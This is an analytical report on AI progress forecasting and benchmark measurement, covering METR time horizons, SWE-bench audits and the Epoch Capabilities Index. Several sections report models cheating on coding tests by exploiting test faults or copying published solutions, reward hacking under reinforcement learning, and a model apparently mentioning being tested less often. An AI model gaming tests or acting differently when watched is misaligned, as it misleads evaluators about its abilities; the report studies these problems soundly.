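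If AI took on a growing share of research while the rate of progress stayed flat, that would count against the view that progress will speed up. Some evidence already points this way. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano suggesting that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the recent acceleration, though it doesn't settle how much AI contributed. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI used a measure similar to METR's and found only a small increase in its own models' rate of progress. Neither finding rules out a feedback loop that is only beginning, but both make it harder to treat one company's doubling as the pace of the whole field.

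A much smaller gain in 2027, with no cut in spending and no deliberate pause, would count against the steady-growth view and favour the fizzle view. A much larger gain, with no matching increase in inputs, would favour acceleration instead. Erdil also expects that by next year AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, the online games store, and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed. If both predictions failed badly, even steady growth would look doubtful. If both came true, that would be only weak evidence of acceleration, since Erdil expects these abilities without an explosion.

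The condition about deliberate slowdowns makes the November forecasts harder to score. Anthropic has already put off pretraining its next model, and other companies may do the same. If no Superhuman AI Researcher exists at the end of 2027, the forecasters could blame the delays. That would be a fair excuse if the delays totaled a year, but not if they totaled six weeks.

### How earlier forecasts have fared

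*AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred in its first year, but its authors had not expected all of it to happen on schedule. When the scenario came out, Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion was 2028, and most of his co-authors put it later, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. That post suggests reading the scenario as roughly 80th-percentile fast, which means that progress should be slower than it describes about four times in five.

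In February 2026 the authors put actual progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. The blog Second Thoughts pointed out that this average mainly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data centre construction. AI company revenue was at 80% of the prediction, and a member of the AI Futures Project later replied that revenue had since overtaken the prediction. But uplift, the amount by which AI speeds up people's work, had reached only 17% of the predicted value. Part of that error arose because the scenario came out before a METR study in which AI tools slowed programmers down, and so overestimated how much AI was helping in early 2025 (AI Futures Project, 2026).

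On real research tasks, the error looks even larger. Naam calculates that the scenario overestimated by a factor of more than 100 how long a task AI can complete with 80% reliability. The comparison is harsh, because the scenario used benchmark-style task lengths and included a warning that real work might differ.

Yet by November the AI Futures Project calculated that AI's contribution to Anthropic's pace was five months ahead of the scenario. Nine months earlier, the estimated uplift was only 17% of what the scenario predicted. Either AI became far more useful to researchers in that time, or the two estimates measure different things. A difference in measurement probably explains some of the change, because the later figure describes one company's progress on well-specified tests.

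The group has moved its forecast dates both later and earlier. In December 2025, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that by April, Kokotajlo's median for that milestone had moved from late 2029 to the middle of 2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened their timelines slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and felt "somewhat more confident". The large revision came twelve weeks later.

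Forecasters who reason well can still make swings like these. But they should expect their next estimate, on average, to equal their present one. If they expect it to be earlier, they should move their present estimate now. thezvi argues that forecasters failed to do this before the November revisions, because the companies had already described the acceleration and forecasters should have believed them months before. That is a little unfair, since AI companies benefit from appearing to progress quickly, and it was reasonable to wait for outsiders to check.

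Cotra's recent forecasts have been too low. In January 2026, when the best model could complete five-hour software tasks about half the time, she predicted that this would rise to 24 hours by the end of the year, with a range of 15 to 40. In February METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and she raised her guess to more than 100. METR's estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, and METR had only 19 tasks longer than eight hours. Cotra also doubted that METR could build enough longer tasks to measure models through the end of the year, so it may never be possible to score her revised guess properly.

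Cotra made an older and more instructive error in her 2020 model of when transformative AI would arrive, and the researcher Tom Davidson made the same one in a later model. According to a retrospective by the blogger Scott Alexander, quoted by a reader in the comments on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, both came close on how much companies would spend and how cheap computing would become. But they assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, and the actual figure was about 200%. Cotra had taken her figure mainly from one paper about one image-recognition task. Over five years, 30% growth multiplies efficiency by 3.7 and 200% growth multiplies it by 243, so the estimate was too low by a factor of about 65.

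Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, also appears to have underestimated the pace of AI progress. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he wrote that automating AI research before 2028 would probably require a trend-breaking breakthrough. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Christiano says his own most obvious mistake has been expecting slower progress.

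Larger groups have also tended to underestimate progress. Todd compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, had underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders expected slightly faster progress than occurred, and Todd suggests reading their "six months" as six to 18 months. Sarma and colleagues point out that the median long-range estimate of 2047 in the 2023 survey of AI researchers was 13 years earlier than the median in a survey taken a year before.

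Most forecasters underestimated how quickly models would improve, while *AI 2027* overestimated how soon models would speed up people's work. Today's forecasts are not necessarily too slow as well, because many forecasters now expect much faster progress than they did and may have overcorrected. Sarma and colleagues also stress that few forecasts in this field have resolved. Accurately predicting next year's test scores is only limited evidence that a forecaster will be right about superintelligence.

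### When a past trend is a good guide

Extrapolation works best when people know what causes a trend and have reason to think the cause will persist. A demographer can predict next year's number of ten-year-olds quite well because nearly all of them are nine today. Sarma and colleagues regard trends in computing power as one of the more dependable inputs to AI forecasts because those trends follow from the economics of hardware.

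A trend that depends on a succession of new methods is less secure. Suppose AI progress has needed a new method three times, and each time one arrived soon enough to keep the curve smooth. Ten years of monthly scores would then include only three observations of whether a new method arrives in time, even though they would look like 120 observations of a dependable trend. If we start with no idea how often new methods arrive in time, three successes out of three imply an 80% chance that the next one will, but only a 57% chance that the next three all will.

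But when one source of gains weakens, companies move money and researchers to others, so new methods do not appear by luck alone. Chipmakers kept increasing the number of transistors on a chip for decades this way, through many changes of manufacturing technique. If investment in the search for new methods is the underlying cause of AI progress, the trend has a single cause after all, and its future depends on whether that investment keeps growing and still buys as much progress.

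Extrapolation also becomes less reliable the further it goes. Lifland and colleagues admitted in August that nobody knows what length of task an AI would have to complete before it could replace a company's programmers, or whether any finite length would be enough. They now prefer to extrapolate coding uplift. If U is the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, then U − 1 is the extra speed, and they assume that it doubles at regular intervals:

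U(t) = 1 + (U₀ − 1) × 2^(t/T),

where U₀ is the uplift today and T is the doubling time. Take U₀ = 1.5 and T = 6 months as an illustration. Uplift then reaches 2 after six months, 3 after a year and 5 after 18 months. If today's uplift is really 1.25, each of those levels arrives six months later. If the doubling time is really a year, the last one takes three years instead of 18 months. Small errors in measuring the recent rate can therefore move the forecast by more than a year.

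If inputs keep growing, it is reasonable to extend the same index by another year, and anyone who predicts a sharp break has the burden of proof. Predicting a Superhuman AI Researcher also requires a guess about how high the index must go before a company would rather rely on AI than employ the best human researchers. Past trends cannot show how high that is, because no company has yet faced the choice.

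## How frontier models are tested, and how test results mislead

Arguments about whether AI progress will continue rely heavily on test scores. But the same model can score differently on two tests if the testers change the tasks, the harness, the amount of computation they allow or the way they grade answers.

### From a set of tasks to a published score

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the nonprofit produces a time horizon. METR chooses tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and results that a computer can grade. It pays skilled professionals to attempt most of them and measures each task's difficulty by the geometric mean of the successful times. Where it has no reliable human times, it uses expert estimates.

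The next step is elicitation, which means getting a model to show what it can do. METR tries the model on a small set of practice tasks, picks a suitable harness and fixes faults that would make the model fail for reasons unrelated to its ability. The model then makes six attempts at each task in a larger, separate set, within limits on time and tokens, for a total of roughly a thousand runs. In theory the runs take a day, but the whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks because software breaks and tasks need repairs.

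A program grades the runs. Language models, keyword searches and people look for cheating, and several reviewers decide how to score the suspicious runs. METR then fits a curve to the results. If t is the time a task takes a person and h is the model's 50% time horizon, we can write the curve as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model succeeds half the time.

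METR does not test every model, and it publishes an estimate once the model is public and METR trusts the figure. In May 2026 it listed Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 among the models for which it had no estimate, so a gap in its chart does not mean that progress paused.

Developers also test their own models and publish the results in a system card, a document about a model's abilities and risks. They have the most access to the models, but they choose which results to include. Amin (2026) notes in *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* that most scores for frontier models come from the developers themselves, and that independent checks follow weeks or months later.

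Outside evaluators sometimes get early access, on the developer's terms. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the finished model, a "railfree" version, the model's raw reasoning and a guide to OpenAI's harness. In return, METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post. METR understood this review as a check for confidential information and did not change its conclusions. But it acknowledged that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. Anthropic later used similar rights to redact most of the key evidence from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

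Leaderboards test many models with one set-up, which makes scores easier to compare if the set-up works. Before publishing its own results on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Pro, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) checked that it could reproduce the scores OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.4. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* also describes faults that staff found and fixed in the testing software. A group that skipped such checks might have mistaken those faults for failures by the models.

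### Errors that make progress look larger

A model may have seen the test questions or answers during training, which researchers call contamination. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a search for contamination in GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Another model, GPT-5, questioned each one about the benchmark's problems for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced details of some problems or their solutions, and Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. OpenAI also found that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen, though it did not estimate how many points this added to a typical score.

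Selective reporting exaggerates progress even when the test is sound. Suppose a developer tries five equally good settings and reports only the best score. If chance varies each score with a standard deviation of about two points, the reported score will be 2.3 points too high on average. In Amin's data, which run to March 2026, the top five models on SWE-bench Verified were only 1.3 points apart, so a 2.3-point error could determine which company seemed to lead.

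Models can also cheat. Reinforcement learning rewards whatever the scoring rule accepts, which may teach a model to satisfy the rule without doing the task. In June 2026 Artificial Analysis removed SWE-bench Pro from its Coding Agent Index because some models had copied solutions from a project's history. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, replacing the test raised the score of GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex harness from 65 to 76. That put it ahead of Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, which had 73, although neither model had changed.

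### Errors that make progress look smaller

Flawed questions limit scores, because even a better model cannot earn points for correct answers that are marked wrong. Even a flawless benchmark becomes saturated once the best models solve nearly everything in it.

A time horizon has no maximum, but saturation makes it unstable. With β = 1 in the formula above, a model that succeeds on 90% of 16-hour tasks has a horizon of 144 hours, while one that succeeds on 95% has a horizon of 304 hours. METR would need many long tasks to tell those success rates apart, but only five of its 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November it added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot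 Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

A weak harness or too little inference compute can also hide a model's ability. If a new model works best over long attempts, a token limit chosen for its predecessor will cut some of them off. Amin compared GPT-5.4 at two levels of inference compute and found that the higher one raised its science score by 7.8 points relative to what its coding score would predict. Harnesses can matter as much. One model's results on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3 differed widely between two harnesses.

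Outsiders may also be testing models that are older than a company's latest. Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 estimated that the company's progress had sped up by a factor of 1.7. METR estimated 1.9, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) attributes the difference to METR including models that Anthropic had not released. The 95% interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, so the two estimates are statistically hard to tell apart. But thezvi argues that the unreleased models also change the shape of the trend. With public models alone, one could still say that Mythos was a single jump and that progress had otherwise continued at its old pace.

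An error that stays the same size over time distorts estimates of the level of capability more than estimates of its growth rate. If every time horizon is twice as long as it should be, the doubling time is still correct. The LessWrong user ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in the human times. Individual horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. ErnestScribbler did not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are. Contamination, cheating and saturation are a bigger problem for estimates of the growth rate, because all three can grow as models improve.

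### OpenAI's audits of two coding benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets a description of the problem and the project's code, and has to write a fix without seeing the tests that grade it. In the six months before February 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the benchmark caused the slowdown.

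OpenAI selected the 138 problems that its older model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests required a particular function name that the problem description never mentioned, and others checked for features that weren't in the description.

That makes 82 flawed problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark. If no model could pass those legitimately, the ceiling would be 83.6%. On that assumption, the best models went from 8.7 points below the ceiling to 2.7 points below it in six months, closing about two thirds of the gap. The apparent slowdown is therefore poor evidence that progress will fizzle, although some of the gain may have come from contamination.

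A score far above 83.6% is suspect. The AI Index for 2026 gives a figure of nearly 100%, which is hard to reconcile with that ceiling or with OpenAI's record of 80.9%. The index may have used a different scale, such as a percentage of human performance.

OpenAI advised other developers to switch to SWE-bench Pro. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) had introduced it as a harder benchmark that was more resistant to contamination. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Someone could have concluded that AI coding progress was levelling off or speeding up, depending on whether they followed only Verified or only Pro.

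OpenAI then audited Pro in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. A researcher working with AI agents judged 200 of them broken, and a separate group of engineers, five per task, judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of Pro's tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

By these numbers, the top model passed some tasks that it should not have been able to pass, or that were too easy to pass. Its score of 80.3% means it passed 587 tasks. By the lower count of broken tasks, only 531 were sound, so it passed at least 56 broken ones. By the higher count, it passed at least 105. This is partly because some tests were so lax that an incomplete fix could pass. A model might also have remembered the published solution, copied it or guessed what the test required.

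The audit of Verified examined only problems that models often failed, so it was unlikely to find lax tests. Problems that models passed with poor solutions would be among the other 362. So models could honestly solve at most 83.6% of the problems, but their real ability could still have been lower than their scores.

OpenAI also had a stake in the outcome. In Artificial Analysis' runs, GPT-5.5 with Codex scored 31 on SWE-bench Pro and between 64 and 84 on other tests. The detail in both audits makes them credible, but it would be better if someone without a competing model repeated them.

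### Three readings of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated runs in which the model cheated. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol did this more often than any other public model METR had tested in its standard harness. The last column compares each resulting estimate with the one for Claude Opus 4.6, which METR corrected to about 12 hours in March.

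| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Doublings since Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | None |
| Discard the runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | About 2.6 |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given | At least 4.5 |

If the pace METR had found before, one doubling every four months, had continued, the result would have been about 24 hours. People who expected a fizzle could therefore cite the first row, and those who expected an explosion could cite the last, so the same runs give little reason to favor either view (the likelihood ratio between them is close to 1).

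No way of handling runs in which a model cheats is clearly right. Counting cheating as failure underestimates a model that could have solved the task honestly but found a shortcut first. Counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding the runs left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. METR also suspects that the wording of the instructions affects how often a model cheats, so a different prompt might have produced a different time horizon.

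METR considered none of the three figures robust. It relied on other benchmark results from OpenAI and on the long-term trend, and concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. That was a sensible way to judge the risk from one model, but the conclusion is not evidence that the trend has continued, because METR had already assumed that it would.

A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that Apollo Research, another group with early access, found that Sol mentioned being tested far less often than GPT-5.5 did. Outsiders can't easily tell whether Sol recognised tests less often or just mentioned them less often.

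### The public record behind the forecasts

Fabricio Costa, a researcher and consultant, wanted to forecast AI milestones from public data but found that the data would not support his planned analysis. He instead audited the public record up to 12 August 2026 in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026). He collected 144 dated events, such as releases, test results and corrections, for 62 AI systems and 12 versions of benchmarks. Of the systems, 35 were open-weight, meaning that their developers let others download them, and 27 were closed.

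Costa wanted to relate capability to the computing power used to train each system. He found no estimate of training compute for 19 of the 27 closed systems, including every closed system from 2026 in his sample. All the open-weight systems had an estimate, but METR had not measured a time horizon for any of them. Only seven systems had both figures. That is too few to show how much progress depends on computing power, and therefore how much a limit on computing power would slow it.

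He also compared METR's first set of tasks with its 2026 replacement, using seven models METR had tested on both. The slope of new scores against old, on a logarithmic scale, was 1.206, with a 95% interval from 1.021 to 1.390. So two models that were one doubling apart on the old tasks were about 1.2 doublings apart on the new ones. The change of tasks alone would shorten a doubling time of seven months to 5.8 months. The new set may well be better, but a chart that joined old scores to new ones would show a false acceleration.

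For six models tested on both MMLU, an older knowledge test, and its successor MMLU-Pro, the slope was about 1 on one mathematical scale and nearly 2 on another. With so few models, Costa could reliably detect only distortions of around 25%. He estimated that detecting a 10% distortion would require 23 to 31 models tested on both.

METR supplied 52 of the 71 quantitative results in the audit, or 73%. These results are useful, but they all come from one set of tasks. A mistake in those tasks could affect all of them, and no other group has a comparable series that would expose it.

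Costa's paper is a single-author preprint. He chose the 62 systems himself, so the percentages describe his sample and not all AI research. Companies have private records that may be much better, but forecasters outside those companies mostly have to work with data like his.

### How to check a claim about a new model

When a company announces that its new model beats the previous one by ten points on a coding benchmark, readers can start by checking who ran the test. If the company did, they can look for an outside group that has tested both models, and find out whether that group needed the company's permission to publish.

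A fair comparison between an old model and a new one uses the same version of the benchmark, the same harness and the same inference compute. If the new model was given more compute, the relevant comparison is the old model's score with that same amount. A gain that disappears when compute is equal may still be useful to customers, but it is weak evidence that the underlying model has improved.

The next step is to find out how many of the questions are flawed and work out the highest score a model could reach honestly. A gain of two points just below that limit may be more impressive than a gain of ten in the middle of the scale. A score above the limit needs an explanation. The testers should also report how they looked for memorised answers and cheating, how many runs they flagged, and what the score would be if those runs were counted differently. If the conclusion depends on how they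 are counted, as it did for Sol, it is best to wait for another test.

Ideally, the next test would use new, unpublished questions and come from a different group. OpenAI recommends benchmarks in which experts write the tasks privately and trained reviewers grade the answers. This makes contamination and shortcuts less likely but costs far more.

If the gain holds up, the next step is to compare it with what each view predicted before the announcement. For example, if the usual gain between models is five points and six of the announced ten came from a bigger budget, the remaining four are slightly less than steady growth would predict. In that case, the announcement is no reason to think that progress is speeding up.

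## Whether overall capability scores have left their trend, and where Claude Opus falls

Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, so a single benchmark can rarely show whether progress has sped up over a longer period. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids this problem by combining many benchmarks into one scale.

### How the index joins different tests

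The ECI uses item response theory, a method that examiners also use to compare students who sat different papers. Each model i gets one number, its ability θ_i. Each benchmark j gets two, a difficulty b_j and a slope a_j. The model's expected score on the benchmark is then

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a_j(θ_i − b_j))).

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the benchmark's slope determines how quickly scores rise as ability increases. Epoch doesn't decide by hand which tests are hard. A computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the recorded scores. For example, GPT-5 mini at medium effort scored 78% on a set of practice competition problems and 19% on the research-level benchmark FrontierMath, and results like these raise FrontierMath's estimated difficulty.

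The method can compare two models that share no test, as long as other models link them. Suppose an old model, A, took only an easy test, X, and a new model, B, took only a hard test, Y. A third model, C, took both. For simplicity, let both slopes be 1. A scored 50% on X, so A's ability equals X's difficulty, and we can call both 0. C scored 88% on X, so the formula gives it an ability of 2. C scored 12% on Y, so Y's difficulty is 2 above C's ability, or 4. B scored 50% on Y, so B's ability is also 4.

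B is therefore four units ahead of A. The formula also predicts unmeasured scores of about 2% for A on Y and about 98% for B on X. But the comparison depends on C. If a different harness had raised C's score on Y from 12% to 16%, B's estimated ability would have been about 3.7. The real index has many such links, so it is less sensitive to any one of them.

Epoch AI then stretches and shifts the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The scale has no maximum. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a score. Epoch combines results reported by developers with results from its own tests and independent leaderboards. Because Epoch fits all the results together, new ones can change the score of an old model that nobody has retested.

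### The frontier since 2023

Epoch AI drew two trend lines through the record-setting models in its data of 1 September 2026. One starts with OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024 and covers reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. The other covers models without this training, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. The record rose by 14 points a year among reasoning models and by 6 points a year among the others.

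Since September 2024 the frontier has stayed close to a straight line. Anthropic's Fable 5 set the last record in that data on 9 June, scoring 162.5 when the line was at 162.0. No model had beaten it by September, when the line had reached about 165, so anyone who checked the index then could have suspected a slowdown.

By late November the best score was 173, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2*, a page that compares that model with others. This was above the roughly 168.5 that Epoch's September line had predicted for that time, but within the 90% prediction interval for a new record-setter, which ran from 165 to 174.7. Part of the excess comes from changes to the scale. Epoch had since re-estimated the scores, which raised GPT-5.2, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 by between one and two points each.

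A comparison on the newer scale avoids that problem. GPT-5.2 Pro, which held the record in December 2025, now has a score of 157. The frontier has risen 16 points since then, in at most 11 and a half months. At a rate of 14 points a year, it would have risen 13 or 14. The standard GPT-5.2, which ranked second in the world when OpenAI released it, now ranks 44th.

Single scores are too imprecise for a difference of two or three points to mean much. Epoch's 90% interval for Fable 5 ran from 159.3 to 165.8, a range as wide as five months of progress at the recent rate. Still, the frontier would now be below 150 if it had kept rising at 6 points a year, the rate for non-reasoning models. Progress moved from that trend to a faster one two years ago, and it is still disputed whether progress is now leaving the faster trend.

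### How Epoch tested for acceleration

A curve with more freedom to bend will always fit past data at least as well as a straight line. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) therefore compared eight curves by how well they predicted scores that were not used to fit them. The curves ranged from a single straight line to a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a finite date.

The procedure imitates a forecaster. Epoch fits each curve to the data up to some date, uses it to predict the following months and measures the error as

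RMSE = √(average of (actual score − predicted score)²).

Then it adds the next observation, fits the curve again and repeats. Before comparing the curves, the group chose errors over the next six months as its main measure. It also tried several ways of preparing the data. One draws a line between consecutive records and measures it daily, so that companies don't appear to progress faster just because they release models more often. Finally, the group removed observations one at a time, or in blocks, to see whether a different curve would take the lead.

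Epoch applied this to four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems. The first three showed strong evidence of acceleration. Across those three, two straight lines described the data best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

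WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted its scores best. Epoch suggests that the test conditions may be the cause. Models get five attempts to submit working code without outside tools, and developers have not focused their reinforcement learning on working that way. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change in the trend. However, the measures that did accelerate are concentrated in programming and mathematics, the fields best suited to reinforcement learning. The WeirdML result would be expected if the faster progress were narrower than the index suggests.

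The size and date of the change are less certain than its direction. Epoch AI's earlier analysis, *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, placed it in April 2024 and estimated that the ECI's growth had increased by 90%. The newer pair of lines implies that growth more than doubled, and the faster line starts in September. The researchers also knew how well reasoning models had done when they gave them a separate line, and testing on later data does not remove the advantage of choosing a category in hindsight.

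Two straight lines performed well. They describe a rate that rose once and then stayed the same, which fits steady growth. Several curves whose rate keeps rising also performed well in April, so the study does not rule out the view that progress is speeding up. Epoch says it cannot determine a precise rate.

### Whether "linear" means anything on this scale

The ECI has no natural unit. Suppose we replace each ability θ with φ = e^θ and rewrite the formula as

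score = φ^a / (φ^a + e^(ab)).

This predicts exactly the same test scores, but an ability that grows by equal steps in θ grows exponentially in φ. The data alone therefore can't show that progress is linear, because that description depends on a convention about how to write the curve.

When Epoch launched the ECI, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. If that still holds, a gain of 14 points a year means the time horizon doubles 2.8 times a year, a sevenfold increase. People who agree on every test result could still disagree about whether to call this steady or explosive progress.

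Epoch replies that only relative changes in slope matter, which is largely right for a sudden change. Any smooth change to the scale multiplies the slopes just before and just after a break by the same factor, so a doubling of the slope at that point is still a doubling. It also preserves the order of the models and the number of months by which a model is ahead of the trend. The 2024 acceleration also appears in the logarithm of the time horizon, which supports Epoch's argument because the time horizon has a familiar unit.

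The reply works less well for a gradual bend, because changing the index's scale can create or remove one. If the ECI's growth rose from 14 points a year to 16 and then 18, people who think progress is speeding up would also need to show the same bend in a measure with a meaningful unit, such as hours of work or the cost of reaching a fixed score.

### Tests that follow the models

Epoch looks for benchmarks that are widely used and not yet saturated. Developers may train their next models on similar tasks, so an index made of these benchmarks may rise faster than general ability. Epoch acknowledges that developers can optimise for particular benchmarks, and sees some evidence that companies with open-weight models do so more aggressively.

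Combining many benchmarks reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. A developer would have to target most of them to move the index far, but a whole family of tests can be easy to train for. A better check is to follow tests that developers have largely ignored. WeirdML comes closest to this in Epoch's study, and it showed no acceleration.

Another weakness is that the index needs a supply of hard tests. By the formula, one extra unit of ability raises the expected score by about a × p × (1 − p), where p is the current score. At 50% this is 0.25a, but at 97% it is only 0.03a, so the test is about a ninth as sensitive. In late November the best model on Epoch's list had 97% on the science test GPQA Diamond and 100% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath. On SWE-bench Verified the best score was 83%, just under the limit of 83.6% implied by OpenAI's audit of flawed problems. At the frontier,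 the index increasingly depends on the tests that the best models have not nearly maxed out. A sudden shortage of these tests could make progress look slower or just make the scores noisier.

### Whether one number can describe a model

Models with similar overall scores can differ widely on individual tests. GPT-5.2 has an ECI of 155 and Opus 4.5 has 152, but GPT-5.2 scored 32% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, against 5% for Opus, and 48% on chess puzzles, against 14%. Opus was ahead on a test of factual knowledge, by 46% to 37%, and on the programming test SWE-bench Verified, by 77% to 74%, so a company choosing a programming assistant would learn little from the overall score.

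In *One Capability or Many?* (2026), Louis Zhu of the University of Oxford examined whether frontier models have one general ability or several. Zhu used Artificial Analysis results on 12 benchmarks, four of which imitate paid professional work or tasks that require tools. The main tests covered 96 configurations (models at particular effort settings) that had a score on every benchmark.

Zhu's analysis gives good support for using a single index. By a standard statistical rule, the benchmarks shared only one factor, a hidden ability that accounts for the way scores rise and fall together. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, the first explained 74.5% of the variation the benchmarks had in common, and the four work-like benchmarks did not form a factor of their own.

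But models could also do better on every test just because they are newer. If chess and translation both improved each year for unrelated reasons, their scores would still rise together. When Zhu adjusted for release date, the first factor's share fell by 14.9 percentage points, to about 60%. So part of the apparent general ability is a shared trend over time, but most of it remains after the adjustment.

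Zhu also tested whether several factors predict a model's score on an unseen benchmark better than one does. With the linear methods that predicted best, using several factors reduced the squared error by 0.037, on a scale where always guessing the average would give an error of about 1. With methods based on decision trees, one factor predicted better. The gain with the linear methods is small, but it suggests that a single index loses some information about what a model can do.

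Epoch publishes separate scores for mathematics, software and cybersecurity partly for this reason. A model that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does as well on mathematics as a typical model with an overall score of 160, but worse on other work. The separate scores are more useful than the overall score for testing the fizzle view. If the mathematics score rose 28 points in a year and the score for everything else stayed flat, an index that weighted the two equally would rise 14 points, exactly on trend, even though progress in most kinds of work had stopped.

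### The Opus models on the public index

The table uses the September scores to compare each Opus model with the line Epoch drew through the record-setting reasoning models. The last column converts each model's gap from the line into months at the line's rate.

| Model | Released | ECI | Epoch's line on that date | Months behind the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | May 2025 | 143.0 | 147.1 | 3.4 |
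| Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | 144.4 | 150.0 | 4.7 |
| Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 150.0 | 154.3 | 3.7 |
| Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 155.0 | 157.1 | 1.8 |
| Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 155.9 | 159.9 | 3.3 |
| Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | 157.7 | 161.5 | 3.2 |
| Opus 5 | July 2026 | 161.6 | 163.7 | 1.8 |

All seven Opus models were behind the line, partly because they were being compared with more expensive models. OpenAI set ten of the line's 13 records, five of them with "pro" versions that use extra inference compute. From Opus 4 to Opus 5, Opus scores rose about 16 points a year, slightly faster than the frontier, which narrowed the gap.

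Rates of progress calculated from neighbouring releases are much less stable. Opus 4.7 gained less than a point on Opus 4.6 in ten weeks, a rate of about 5 points a year. Opus 5 then gained almost four points on Opus 4.8 in eight weeks, a rate of about 25 points a year. Each difference is smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. Someone who relied on a single pair could have concluded that progress was fizzling or, three months later, that it was exploding.

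### Anthropic's own index and the Mythos jump

Anthropic computes a version of the index, the AECI, for its own models. According to hugobowne's *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the AECI uses the same kind of statistics but adds Anthropic's internal benchmarks. It also covers models the company has not released. Outsiders cannot check the internal benchmarks, and AECI scores are not interchangeable with Epoch's.

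In April 2026 Anthropic fitted a straight line to the scores of eight of its frontier models up to Opus 4.6, with a slope of about 13.6 points a year. Claude Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April, scored about 5.8 points above that line. The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) lists its score as 159.2. Opus 4.7 came out nine days later and scored about 1.0 point above the line, which Anthropic considered within the normal error. At the old rate of progress, Mythos Preview was five months ahead of the trend and Opus 4.7 was less than one month ahead.

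Anthropic also measured how much Mythos Preview had steepened its trend, and the result depended on where it assumed the change began. The slope increased by a factor of 1.86 if the change began at Opus 4.5, and by a factor of 4.28 if it began at Opus 4.6. The second figure depends almost entirely on one new model, so it is better evidence of how far that model stood out than of a lasting rate.

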